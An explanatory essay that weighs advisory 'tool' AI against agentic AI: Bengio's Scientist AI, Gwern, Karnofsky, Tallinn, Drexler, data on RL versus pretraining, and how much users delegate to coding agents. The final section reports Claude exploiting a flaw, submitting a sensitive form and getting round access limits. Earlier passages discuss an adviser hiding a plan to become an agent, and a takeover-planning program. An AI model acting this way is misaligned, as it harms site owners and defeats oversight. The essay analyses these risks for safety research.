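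The 2026 paper proposes testing the predictor directly. Researchers could ask about a claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and check that the predictor treats the two differently. They could also translate or rephrase a question and check that its answers stay consistent. Another option is to retrain an existing language model on rewritten data, which would cost much less than starting from scratch. The safety argument depends on a predictor that doesn't start from a language model, so a good result would be encouraging but incomplete evidence.

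Bengio's confidence is currently based on theory. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. Three months later, he told Wiblin that his growing optimism came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

Cost is a serious obstacle. Training a model to compete with the leading ones would take billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. That should pay for substantial experiments, but a full-scale predictor would still need much more money from companies, governments or donors. Bengio points out that LawZero can reuse much of the data and many of the techniques behind today's models, since the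 main changes are the format of the data and the aim of training, but it would still have to pay for a large training run.

Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable than current models, because if it were, companies would presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that companies didn't yet understand the design, because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that the design performs well. The 2026 paper argues that rewriting adds information to the text and removes none, so the predictor should be able to learn whatever a language model can. The paper describes this ability as a requirement for a successful implementation and doesn't claim that anyone has demonstrated it.

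When Wiblin raised the possibility that the design would come too late, Bengio answered that even a 1% chance of everyone dying justified trying, and that relying on a single approach would be foolish. This is a good argument for funding the research, but the design could still come too late. Starting with a predictor that monitors other systems may help, because LawZero could sell or give it to companies that keep using their own agents. The predictor would still have to understand those agents' plans well enough to foresee harm, which gets harder as the agents become more capable.

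### LawZero's plan to build agents

After the monitoring system, LawZero plans to build an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees. In the Wiblin interview, Bengio said that he had put too much emphasis on the system not being an agent, when the world was demanding agents. As a starting point, the predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A program could then choose an action based on these estimates.

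This resembles Karnofsky's pseudocode with `execute` as its last line. The goals would be in code that people can inspect, which is an advantage over goals that training produces inside a network. But somebody would have to write the safety goal, and would again face Yudkowsky's problem of specifying everything people care about.

Searching for the best action would also require a more reliable predictor. Suppose a program compares a million plans, and the predictor misses a serious danger in one plan out of 10,000. About a hundred dangerous plans would pass the safety check. Some might score especially well, because dangerous shortcuts can be effective. Choosing just one of these plans is enough to cause harm, so the argument that harm requires many coordinated errors no longer applies.

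The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Bengio still considers autonomous agents the central threat from AI. He believes that an agent built from an honest predictor would be different, and told Wiblin that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could be adapted to such an agent. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes these agents as a subject of current research and says that the published safety case doesn't cover them.

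## Whether systems that act become more capable

Bengio's predictor learns only from records that people or other programs have already collected. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a system restricted in this way will end up less intelligent than one that can act. Unlike Gwern's argument about speed, this one concerns the quality of a system's answers, including the plain predictions an adviser gives.

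### Choosing as a kind of action

Gwern uses "action" to mean any choice that affects what a program learns or computes. While a neural network works on an answer, it can concentrate on one part of a photograph, compute for longer on a hard case or look something up in a database. During training, a program can select the examples the network will learn most from. Another program can try different network designs and keep the best. Outside the computer, a system can run an experiment and use the result to plan the next one.

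Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of 99 dogs and one cat. Another thousand photographs of dogs would hardly improve it, but a program that could request photographs of cats would soon fix the problem. Records of human behaviour also have gaps, because competent people avoid the worst mistakes. Go programs trained only on human games could play very badly against an opponent who mirrored their moves, since people almost never play that way.

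Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match an adviser. An agent can act as an adviser by only reporting, so it does equally well when other actions don't help and better when they do.

Gwern states two conditions for the proof. The agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must value results far enough into the future for exploration to be worthwhile. A laboratory robot that is scored only on this week's results would never spend the week calibrating its instruments, even if that improved every later measurement.

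Under these conditions the proof is sound, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible adviser. Developers have limited budgets, and an agent must use some of its training to learn how to act. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build, can take much more computing power to train and sometimes need more data, but expects them to win eventually as computers and datasets grow.

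The definition of action matters more than the proof. If concentrating on part of a photograph is an action, then every modern chatbot acts, and Karnofsky's program would too if it chose which routes to examine first. A program that gives advice could use nearly everything on Gwern's list and still leave the last step to a person.

### Finding a cut-off in seven tests

Choosing what to look at can help greatly. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* starts from the problem of finding a cut-off on a line. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to within one degree, the temperature at which a glue fails. It is somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, so one degree is 1% of the range. Each test heats one joint and shows whether it holds.

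If someone else picked the temperatures at random, the engineer can only find the hottest joint that held and the coolest one that failed. After 100 tests, these are about two degrees apart on average, and their midpoint will usually be within one degree of the temperature at which joints start to fail.

An engineer who chooses each temperature can test the middle of the remaining range and discard half of it every time. If the glue fails at 35.5 degrees, the tests go like this:

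```
test   temperature   result   cut-off is between
1      50.0          fails    0.0 and 50.0
2      25.0          holds    25.0 and 50.0
3      37.5          fails    25.0 and 37.5
4      31.3          holds    31.3 and 37.5
5      34.4          holds    34.4 and 37.5
6      35.9          fails    34.4 and 35.9
7      35.2          holds    35.2 and 35.9
```

Seven tests are enough because halving a range seven times divides it by 128. In general, reaching an error of *e* takes on the order of 1/*e* random tests but only about log₂(1/*e*) chosen ones, so the advantage of choosing tests grows with the accuracy required. An error of 0.01% would take about 10,000 random tests or 14 chosen ones.

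Dasgupta also showed that choosing the tests sometimes gains nothing. Suppose the glue fails only within a single one-degree band. A test that misses the band rules out only the place tested. With 100 possible bands, the engineer would have to test about half of them to have an even chance of finding the right one, in whatever order they chose. Simple halving also depends on reliable results, because one false reading puts all the later tests in the wrong half.

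The successful case doesn't require an agent with goals. Halving is a fixed rule that the engineer could follow by hand, and the outer program around Scientist AI could recommend tests similarly. The example is strong evidence for choosing questions well, but a person can still approve and run all seven tests.

### AlphaGo and learning from play

Gwern's main historical example is AlphaGo, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the next move in a large collection of human games. AlphaGo then played against versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. Gwern credits this self-play with taking it from professional to superhuman strength. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

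Self-play had two advantages over imitation. The network reached positions that had never come up in the human games, and its training rewarded winning rather than playing like a human. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and in 2017 won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

Go suits this method unusually well. A computer can simulate the game exactly, play millions of games quickly and determine with certainty who won. A program that learned to treat patients by trial and error would have to wait years for some of its results and would harm people while it learned.

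### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky became less confident about advisory AI during these years. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, and he explained the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

One of his reasons was that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. AlphaGo shows why that was plausible. A program can score a finished game of Go automatically, but Karnofsky's adviser also had to explain a plan clearly and completely, and nobody has an equally simple way to score such an explanation.

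The other was that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results. Karnofsky's pseudocode had one function for predicting outcomes and another for rating them, and a programmer could examine each. A trained network has billions of numerical settings, with no labels to show which ones predict outcomes. Karnofsky had known of both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He now saw a "greater risk" that the tool approach would be infeasible, though he still thought it had some potential.

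Karnofsky gave more weight to a change in his view of the experts. In 2012 he had guessed that AI researchers ignored the Singularity Institute because they had a good argument against it, probably the distinction between tools and agents. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of very capable AI, and Karnofsky noticed that none of the researchers who discussed it used that argument. His change of mind is therefore weaker evidence about the technology than it might seem.

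Later events partly contradicted his new view. The first AI systems with broad abilities were language models that answered questions, so a general adviser was easier to build than a general agent. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing this, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving right in the end. Karnofsky's worry about inspection has held up better, since researchers can still explain only parts of what happens inside a large network.

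### General ability from many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rejected the assumption that a very capable AI would have to be one agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that general ability could come from a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task such as translation or engineering design. One of these services would develop new ones when people asked for something the collection couldn't do, and the collection could eventually cover every task. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and research could progress without them.

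The argument relies on separating learning from competence. A machine doesn't have to learn on the job as people do. A company with a fleet of self-driving cars can collect the experience of all of them, train one model centrally and copy it to every car, so no single car has to learn on the road. Drexler applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A training program uses rewards to adjust a model, and the finished model can then do a limited task without receiving or seeking any reward.

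Drexler did not think this made AI safe. He warns in the report that the same services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen malicious users and produce addictive applications.

His model has a mixed record. He expected that the best way to build broad abilities would be to combine narrow components. Instead, a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and it learned most of these skills together. One general model has replaced many of the separate services he described.

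His account of learning has proved more accurate. Developers train a language model centrally, then run many copies whose internal settings stay fixed while they work. A copy that spends an afternoon repairing a program keeps nothing from the experience unless the developer saves the record and uses it in later training.

### Prediction as the source of ability

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, compared a language model to a forklift in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (Windows on Theory, 2023). A forklift adds strength to whoever drives it, and a language model can similarly add intelligence to a person or an AI agent. Developers can make such an agent from the model itself through further training or just instructions. Barak thought many competing agents were more likely if most of an agent's intelligence came from a model that many others could also use.

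Barak also replied directly to Gwern, agreeing that agents were useful and that people would build them. He did not argue that a person must always be involved. He argued that the agents' intelligence comes mainly from training on fixed data, which lets a model learn from trillions of small pieces of text. This would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 had gone into predicting text, and the rest into a light adapter that made it useful.

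However, a stage of training that uses a small share of the resources can still add a great deal. Gwern agrees with part of Barak's case, and his essay calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. They disagree about how much it adds once a model has learned from existing data, and researchers have since measured this.

### What each stage of training adds

In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text. Developers measure how well it does this by the *loss*, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the text that actually follows. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses for its models since GPT-3.5. His view is close to Barak's. He thinks other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor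 on a very large body of data.

The losses complicate that view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the progress came almost entirely from later training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

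Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with a more direct comparison. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's own index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures:

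| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

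Reinforcement learning raised o3's score on the index about twice as much as better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's. The comparison is rough, because the models differed in other ways and a point may not mean the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

Part of o3's advantage also comes from thinking for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found from OpenAI's published results that developers typically needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the gain that came from 100 times as much computation per answer. The two methods are related, since reinforcement learning teaches the model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. Gwern's list of actions included deciding how long to compute, which a reasoning model can do without acting on anything outside the computer.

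Other measurements also show that progress sped up around the time reinforcement learning became important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models appeared at about that time, though the timing alone can't show that they caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the speedup may be limited to fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer and reward it.

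Pretraining has since improved again. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's losses started falling with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. This supports Pachocki, but those models had also undergone a lot of reinforcement learning, so the figures don't show how much each stage contributed to the proofs.

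### How the two stages depend on each other

Small experiments can separate the effects of the training stages more cleanly, because the researchers control all of the model's training data. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games, then on examples of reasoning about positions, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

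Models with lower loss after pretraining almost always solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. When total computing was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the total grew, from 5% to 32% for one model size. A language model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

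Shen and colleagues also found that, on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The models became much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but the share of puzzles that the larger models could solve at least once in 16 attempts hardly rose.

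Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found when reinforcement learning gives a model a new ability. They pretrained a small model on arithmetic problems with two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made its first answers more reliable but did not increase the number it could solve given 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what it had mastered, increased that number by up to 42% on the harder problems.

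The model also needed some earlier exposure to a problem's setting. Zhang and colleagues moved the same kind of arithmetic to a new setting, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over when the new setting had made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it had made up 0.1% or none.

These experiments support a position between Gwern's and Barak's. Prediction supplies most of what a model knows and determines how much it can gain from practice, and practice can extend its abilities well beyond the training data. AlphaGo Zero learned through practice alone, but language has far more possible moves than Go, and a language model that started from nothing would almost never produce an answer worth rewarding.

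Reinforcement learning also takes increasing amounts of computation. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes this to how little information each attempt provides. In pretraining, a model learns something from every fragment of text. In reinforcement learning on a long task, it may write a million fragments and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. Ord estimates that this is about a millionth of what the same amount of pretraining would give. A bit about whether a program works may be worth more than a bit about someone's choice of words, but the ratio makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning will replace pretraining altogether.

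### Acting in training and acting in use

None of this evidence depends on a model acting freely once people were using it. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself inside a computer. When it played Lee Sedol, it displayed its moves on a screen and a DeepMind programmer, Aja Huang, placed the stones. Huang provided little human check because he always followed the program, but AlphaGo would have been just as strong if he had been free to refuse its moves.

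The same applies to language models. A developer can reward a model for solving mathematical problems or repairing programs in a closed test environment, then release it as a chatbot that only answers questions but keeps what it learned. A system that only advises people can also run code while preparing an answer, provided the code can't reach anything outside its own environment. Gwern's argument therefore gives developers a strong reason to let AI act during training, but a much weaker one to remove the person from the last step after release.

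The separation is harder to keep where no simulator or automatic check exists. A company that wants an AI to negotiate contracts can't generate millions of realistic negotiations with known outcomes, so records of real ones would be valuable. The AI could still learn from proposals that a person approved before they were sent, but this would produce data more slowly and would rarely show how rejected proposals would have turned out.

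Software can also learn by acting on its users while appearing only to advise them. Gwern's essay describes how YouTube began using reinforcement learning to recommend videos. Earlier software had predicted what a viewer would watch next. The new version also accounted for how each recommendation affected what the viewer did later. One of its developers said in 2019 that it had brought the largest improvement from any single launch in two years. Viewers still chose every video, but the software had learned to lead them towards new interests.

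Keeping a person at the last step also does not remove any goals that a model may have acquired in training, which is why Bengio wants a predictor that never learns from the consequences of its answers. Kaplan has a related worry that proposals to limit pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying that this "may be a more dangerous path".

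## How an adviser is turned into an agent, and how much users now hand over

Developers can let a model act during training and then release it as an adviser, but users can connect it to software that acts. Tallinn raised this in an email of 13 May 2011, which Karnofsky answered with the two-line program that only printed predictions. Tallinn called a very capable oracle inherently unstable because someone could, knowingly or through a bug, attach a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal to it. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them.

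The oracle in this example only answers questions, while the master program does all the acting and needs no intelligence of its own. Tallinn added that the master program could also query the oracle for improvements to the oracle's code and install them, so that a system with no drive to improve itself would start improving.

Later that month he asked whether adding such a loop to Karnofsky's pseudocode would be "rather trivial". Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He doubted that a program able only to send data could do as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person, but he thought the arguments that it would find a way to overpower people were probably correct.

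### A wrapper program at work

Developers now build most AI agents in roughly the way Tallinn described. A *wrapper program* is code that repeatedly queries a model, carries out what it suggests and feeds the result back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison, who defines an agent as software that uses tools over and over in pursuit of a goal. The core of such a program is short:

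```
history = [request]

repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply contains no command:
        show(reply)
        stop
    result = run(reply.command)
    history = history + [reply, result]
```

Suppose an online shop owner writes that discounted invoices show the wrong total and asks for a fix. The table shows an invented but typical run. The test order costs 100 euros before a 10 euro discount and 20% tax.

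| Pass | Command in the model's reply | Result that the wrapper adds to the history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the project for "discount" | Matches in `totals.py` and `test_totals.py` |
| 2 | Open `totals.py` | `total = price * 1.2 - discount` |
| 3 | Run the tests | One failure: expected 108, got 110 |
| 4 | Change the line to `total = (price - discount) * 1.2` | File saved |
| 5 | Run the tests again | All tests pass |
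| 6 | None | The wrapper shows the model's explanation and stops |

On every pass the model produces only text. In a chat window, it could have suggested the same five commands, and the shop owner could have typed each one and pasted back the result. Here, the line containing `run` executes each command instead. A programmer can restore the human check by adding a line before it that asks for approval, or remove the check by deleting the approval line.

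Tallinn was therefore right about how little code it takes to turn an adviser into an agent. Unlike this wrapper, his master program has a measurable goal, such as the level of oxygen, which it could check. Here the goal is a sentence in the history, and the wrapper doesn't check whether the invoices are correct. The loop ends when the model replies without a command, which could happen too early or never. Commercial agents add spending limits, lists of forbidden commands and ways to shorten a long history, but most still rely on the model to judge when the work is finished.

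### Why people add the loop

The shop owner wants correct invoices and has little interest in the line of code that corrects them. Gwern made the same point about customers in general, and AI companies have built their plans around it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects some of their statements from 2025. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the first AI agents to "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to agents, and Google announced a way for users to show an agent a task once and have it learn plans for similar ones. These statements show what the companies hoped to sell, but usage data are better evidence of how much people wanted to buy.

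Waiting for people also takes time. Tallinn predicted in 2011 that groups with competing systems would try to reduce the time each system spent idle before the "next human interaction". *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that, in sessions with Anthropic's model Claude, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person.

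In a 100-minute session with 80 minutes of waiting for staff to answer questions, the agent works for 20 minutes. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten the session by 10 minutes, while halving the waits would shorten it by 40. Such a company gains much more from asking its staff fewer questions than from using a faster model.

Someone who runs six agents leaves most of them waiting while attending to one, and an agent that finishes at midnight may wait until morning with almost nothing lost, so the figure doesn't mean that the company would produce five times as much without its staff. Reading time is a more telling measure. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff responded by building tools that monitor the agents, and the share of interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose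 from 10% to 22%. Anthropic sells these agents and encourages its staff to use them, so other companies probably feel less of this pressure for now.

### Karnofsky's answer on racing

Each delay hurts a group more when it has competitors. Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether rival groups would be under enormous pressure to improve their systems' predictions, spend less time waiting for people and sabotage one another. Karnofsky agreed, especially about sabotage, but did not think the point was very relevant, because he expected the first owner of such a system to win before a race could develop.

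Karnofsky also thought that even a greedy and unethical owner would refuse to let the system act alone. An owner who knew the Singularity Institute's arguments would see the danger, and no available safety research would give them enough confidence to risk it. Karnofsky said that in that position he would have his program repeatedly improve its own prediction function and calculate a plan for taking over the world, until the plan was fast and certain enough. The program would then stop and display the plan to him.

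That program leaves the last step to a person but does everything before it unattended, including changing its own code. It would already need a loop much like Tallinn's, so the owner Karnofsky imagined was less cautious than Karnofsky suggested.

His answer also depended on one group having a decisive lead. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sell competing products, so a customer tired of approving commands can switch to another company. The owner in Karnofsky's example could lose the whole world if the agent behaved badly. The user of a coding agent usually risks only a broken program that an earlier version can replace, so fear of disaster gives them little reason to keep approving each step.

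### An adviser that recommends becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that an advisory AI's advice could lead people to turn it into an agent. Someone might ask the AI for the best way to reach a goal with their money, energy and influence. The AI is also one of their resources, and possibly the most effective one. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

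The plan need not state this openly. One of its many steps might copy the AI's software into an agent. The plan might also lead people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice, which would have much the same effect. Armstrong added that, depending on its preferences, the AI might have a motive to hide this part of the plan.

A reader objected that a tool does nothing by default, so if someone tells it to do a limited task and stop, creating an agent that carries on would disobey the instruction. Another participant answered that a system told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest a plan that would turn it into an agent. The sceptic was unconvinced and argued that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Others asked for an actual design in which the problem would arise. A defender of the argument conceded that it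 was certain only in a toy example, and that working out how far it applied to real systems was a much longer project.

The argument is weak for a question that one answer settles, such as the way to Tunbridge Wells, but stronger for ongoing work. A shop that receives 300 customer emails a day might ask a chatbot how to cope, and connecting a language model to the mailbox could well be good advice. The chatbot could recommend this without wanting to become an agent, because it may simply be the best plan available. The shop owner can still refuse, provided the advice makes clear what the connection would allow the model to do. Armstrong's suggestion that the AI would conceal its plan requires a further assumption about what training has produced.

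People also take such steps without any advice. One participant in the discussion called the progression from question-answerer to tool to agent natural in "process automation". Another asked how to stop people from making a tool more agent-like through small changes that each seem sensible at the time.

### Programming from completion to long tasks

Programming has gone further through this progression than most work. Code editors have long offered to complete a function's name after its first few letters. In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, previewed Copilot, which used an OpenAI model to suggest whole lines and functions. The suggestion appeared in grey, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it or kept typing. At the time, Copilot was an advisory system at level 4 on the ten-level scale.

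After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers could describe a problem and receive a complete piece of code. They then did by hand what a wrapper program does, copying the code into their project, running it and pasting any error message back into the chat.

In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a wrapper for GPT-4 that broke a goal into tasks and worked through them. It attracted enormous interest but often repeated itself or wandered off the task. Tallinn's trivial program existed, and the models were not yet reliable enough to make much use of it. A simple calculation shows why reliability matters so much. If a task needs a certain number of steps and every step must succeed, the chance of finishing is:

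| Chance that each step succeeds | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A model that is right 95% of the time is a useful adviser, because a programmer can discard the occasional bad suggestion, but it almost never finishes a hundred-step task alone. Real agents can do better than the figures in the table, since a failed test gives them a chance to correct a mistake, as on the third pass of the invoice example.

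Agents quickly became more reliable and better at recovering from errors. In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues tested models on 2,294 real problems from public Python projects, and the best one solved about 2%. By the middle of 2025, leading agents solved more than 70% of a human-checked subset of 500 problems. In February 2025, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which could search a project, edit its files and run its tests from a single request.

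The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. This was about an hour in March 2025. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These figures measure difficulty, and an agent may finish a five-hour task much sooner than a person would. If it succeeds only half the time, someone or something still has to check which tasks it completed.

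### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Capable agents have taken over some stages of work more than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated planning (what to do and what counts as done) from execution (which files to change and which commands to run), and judged who had made each decision. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

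People in these sessions decided what they wanted and let the software carry it out. Karnofsky had expected roughly the reverse, that people would let software work out a plan and keep the last step themselves. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was about eight when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of both the planning and execution decisions.

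Users who knew more about the subject handed over more of the work. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Among people with intermediate or greater expertise, 28% to 33% of sessions ended in success verified by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 15% among novices. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who can state exactly which rules a program must follow may count as an expert even if they can't write it. A precise request probably saves the user from correcting the agent later.

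The shares depend on what a classifier counts as a decision and on its estimate of who made it. Anthropic also excluded non-interactive use, in which another program starts the agent and no person takes part as it works. The 70% figure therefore omits a substantial part of all activity, including the sessions where people have handed over the most.

### How long agents work and who approves their actions

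Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy compares users with different amounts of experience. New users have fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and about ten in the second.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code acts without asking for approval | about 20% | more than 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users seem to stop approving actions in advance and step in when they see something going wrong. Anthropic regards this as a change in how they supervise, and their higher rate of interruptions is some evidence for that. But an interruption can prevent harm only if the user is watching and the harmful command has not yet run. More than 90% of turns went uninterrupted, and the data can't show how many of those the user was watching.

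The comparison has other weaknesses. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may simply have taken a while to change the setting. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to reach 750 sessions, the point at which the automatic share passed 40%.

Most unattended work was short. The median turn, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew, with the threshold for the top 0.1% rising from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

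That threshold nearly doubled in about three months, but it didn't jump when new models came out. It should have if ability alone had set the limit, so users were probably learning to trust the agent with larger tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users doubled in a few weeks and the mix of people and projects changed.

Claude Code also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Part of the human check therefore happens at moments the software selects, and Anthropic acknowledges that these may not be the right ones.

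Anthropic examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies build on its models. It estimated that 73% involved a person in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper limit, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic couldn't tell which actions were only tests, or whether a person reviewed the results later.

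### Delegation in ordinary chat

Chat users hand over less, and the trend among them is flatter. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the company's Economic Index, sorts conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user gives an instruction and takes the result, perhaps after asking for changes. In augmentation, the user works through the task with Claude, learns from it or has it check something. PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude's chat service in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025.

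The chat figures are stable partly because coding was moving out of the chat service and into Claude Code, so they increasingly leave out the users who delegate most. The categories also don't show who takes the last step. Someone who tells Claude to translate a letter counts under automation, but still decides whether to send it.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also scored higher for autonomy than chats using the same model. This supports Tallinn's view that the program around a model can change how the model behaves, although the difference may also arise because people who want to delegate choose Claude Code.

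*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), OpenAI's largest published study of ChatGPT, classified 49% of messages as asking (seeking information or advice), 40% as doing (requesting a finished piece of work) and 11% as expressing a thought or feeling. Doing made up 56% of messages about work. Asking had grown faster than doing over the previous year.

"Doing" is a misleading word, since most of the "doing" at work was writing. For example, ChatGPT drafted an email and the user sent it. The study covered consumer accounts and ended in the middle of 2025, so it left out most use by companies and by other programs. Among these users, advice was still the most common thing people wanted from a chatbot, but the data can't show how much they would hand over to software that could act for them.

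### Agents with access to people's accounts

By late 2026, OpenAI and Meta offered personal agents, called Dots and Muse, that act through their users' own accounts. An agent with access to someone's mailbox can send email. Anthropic used this as its example of an irreversible action, and found it rare in its sample. Unlike a change to a file, which a programmer can test and undo, an email can't be recalled once its recipient has read it.

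Experts still steer the software a good deal where they can compare its results with their own work. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure counts a person who rewrote half the code the same as one who added a sentence to the request.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude, acting on the open internet, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, and got round limits on the data and pages it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified them and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world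 impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, and nobody had asked Claude to attack anything. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.

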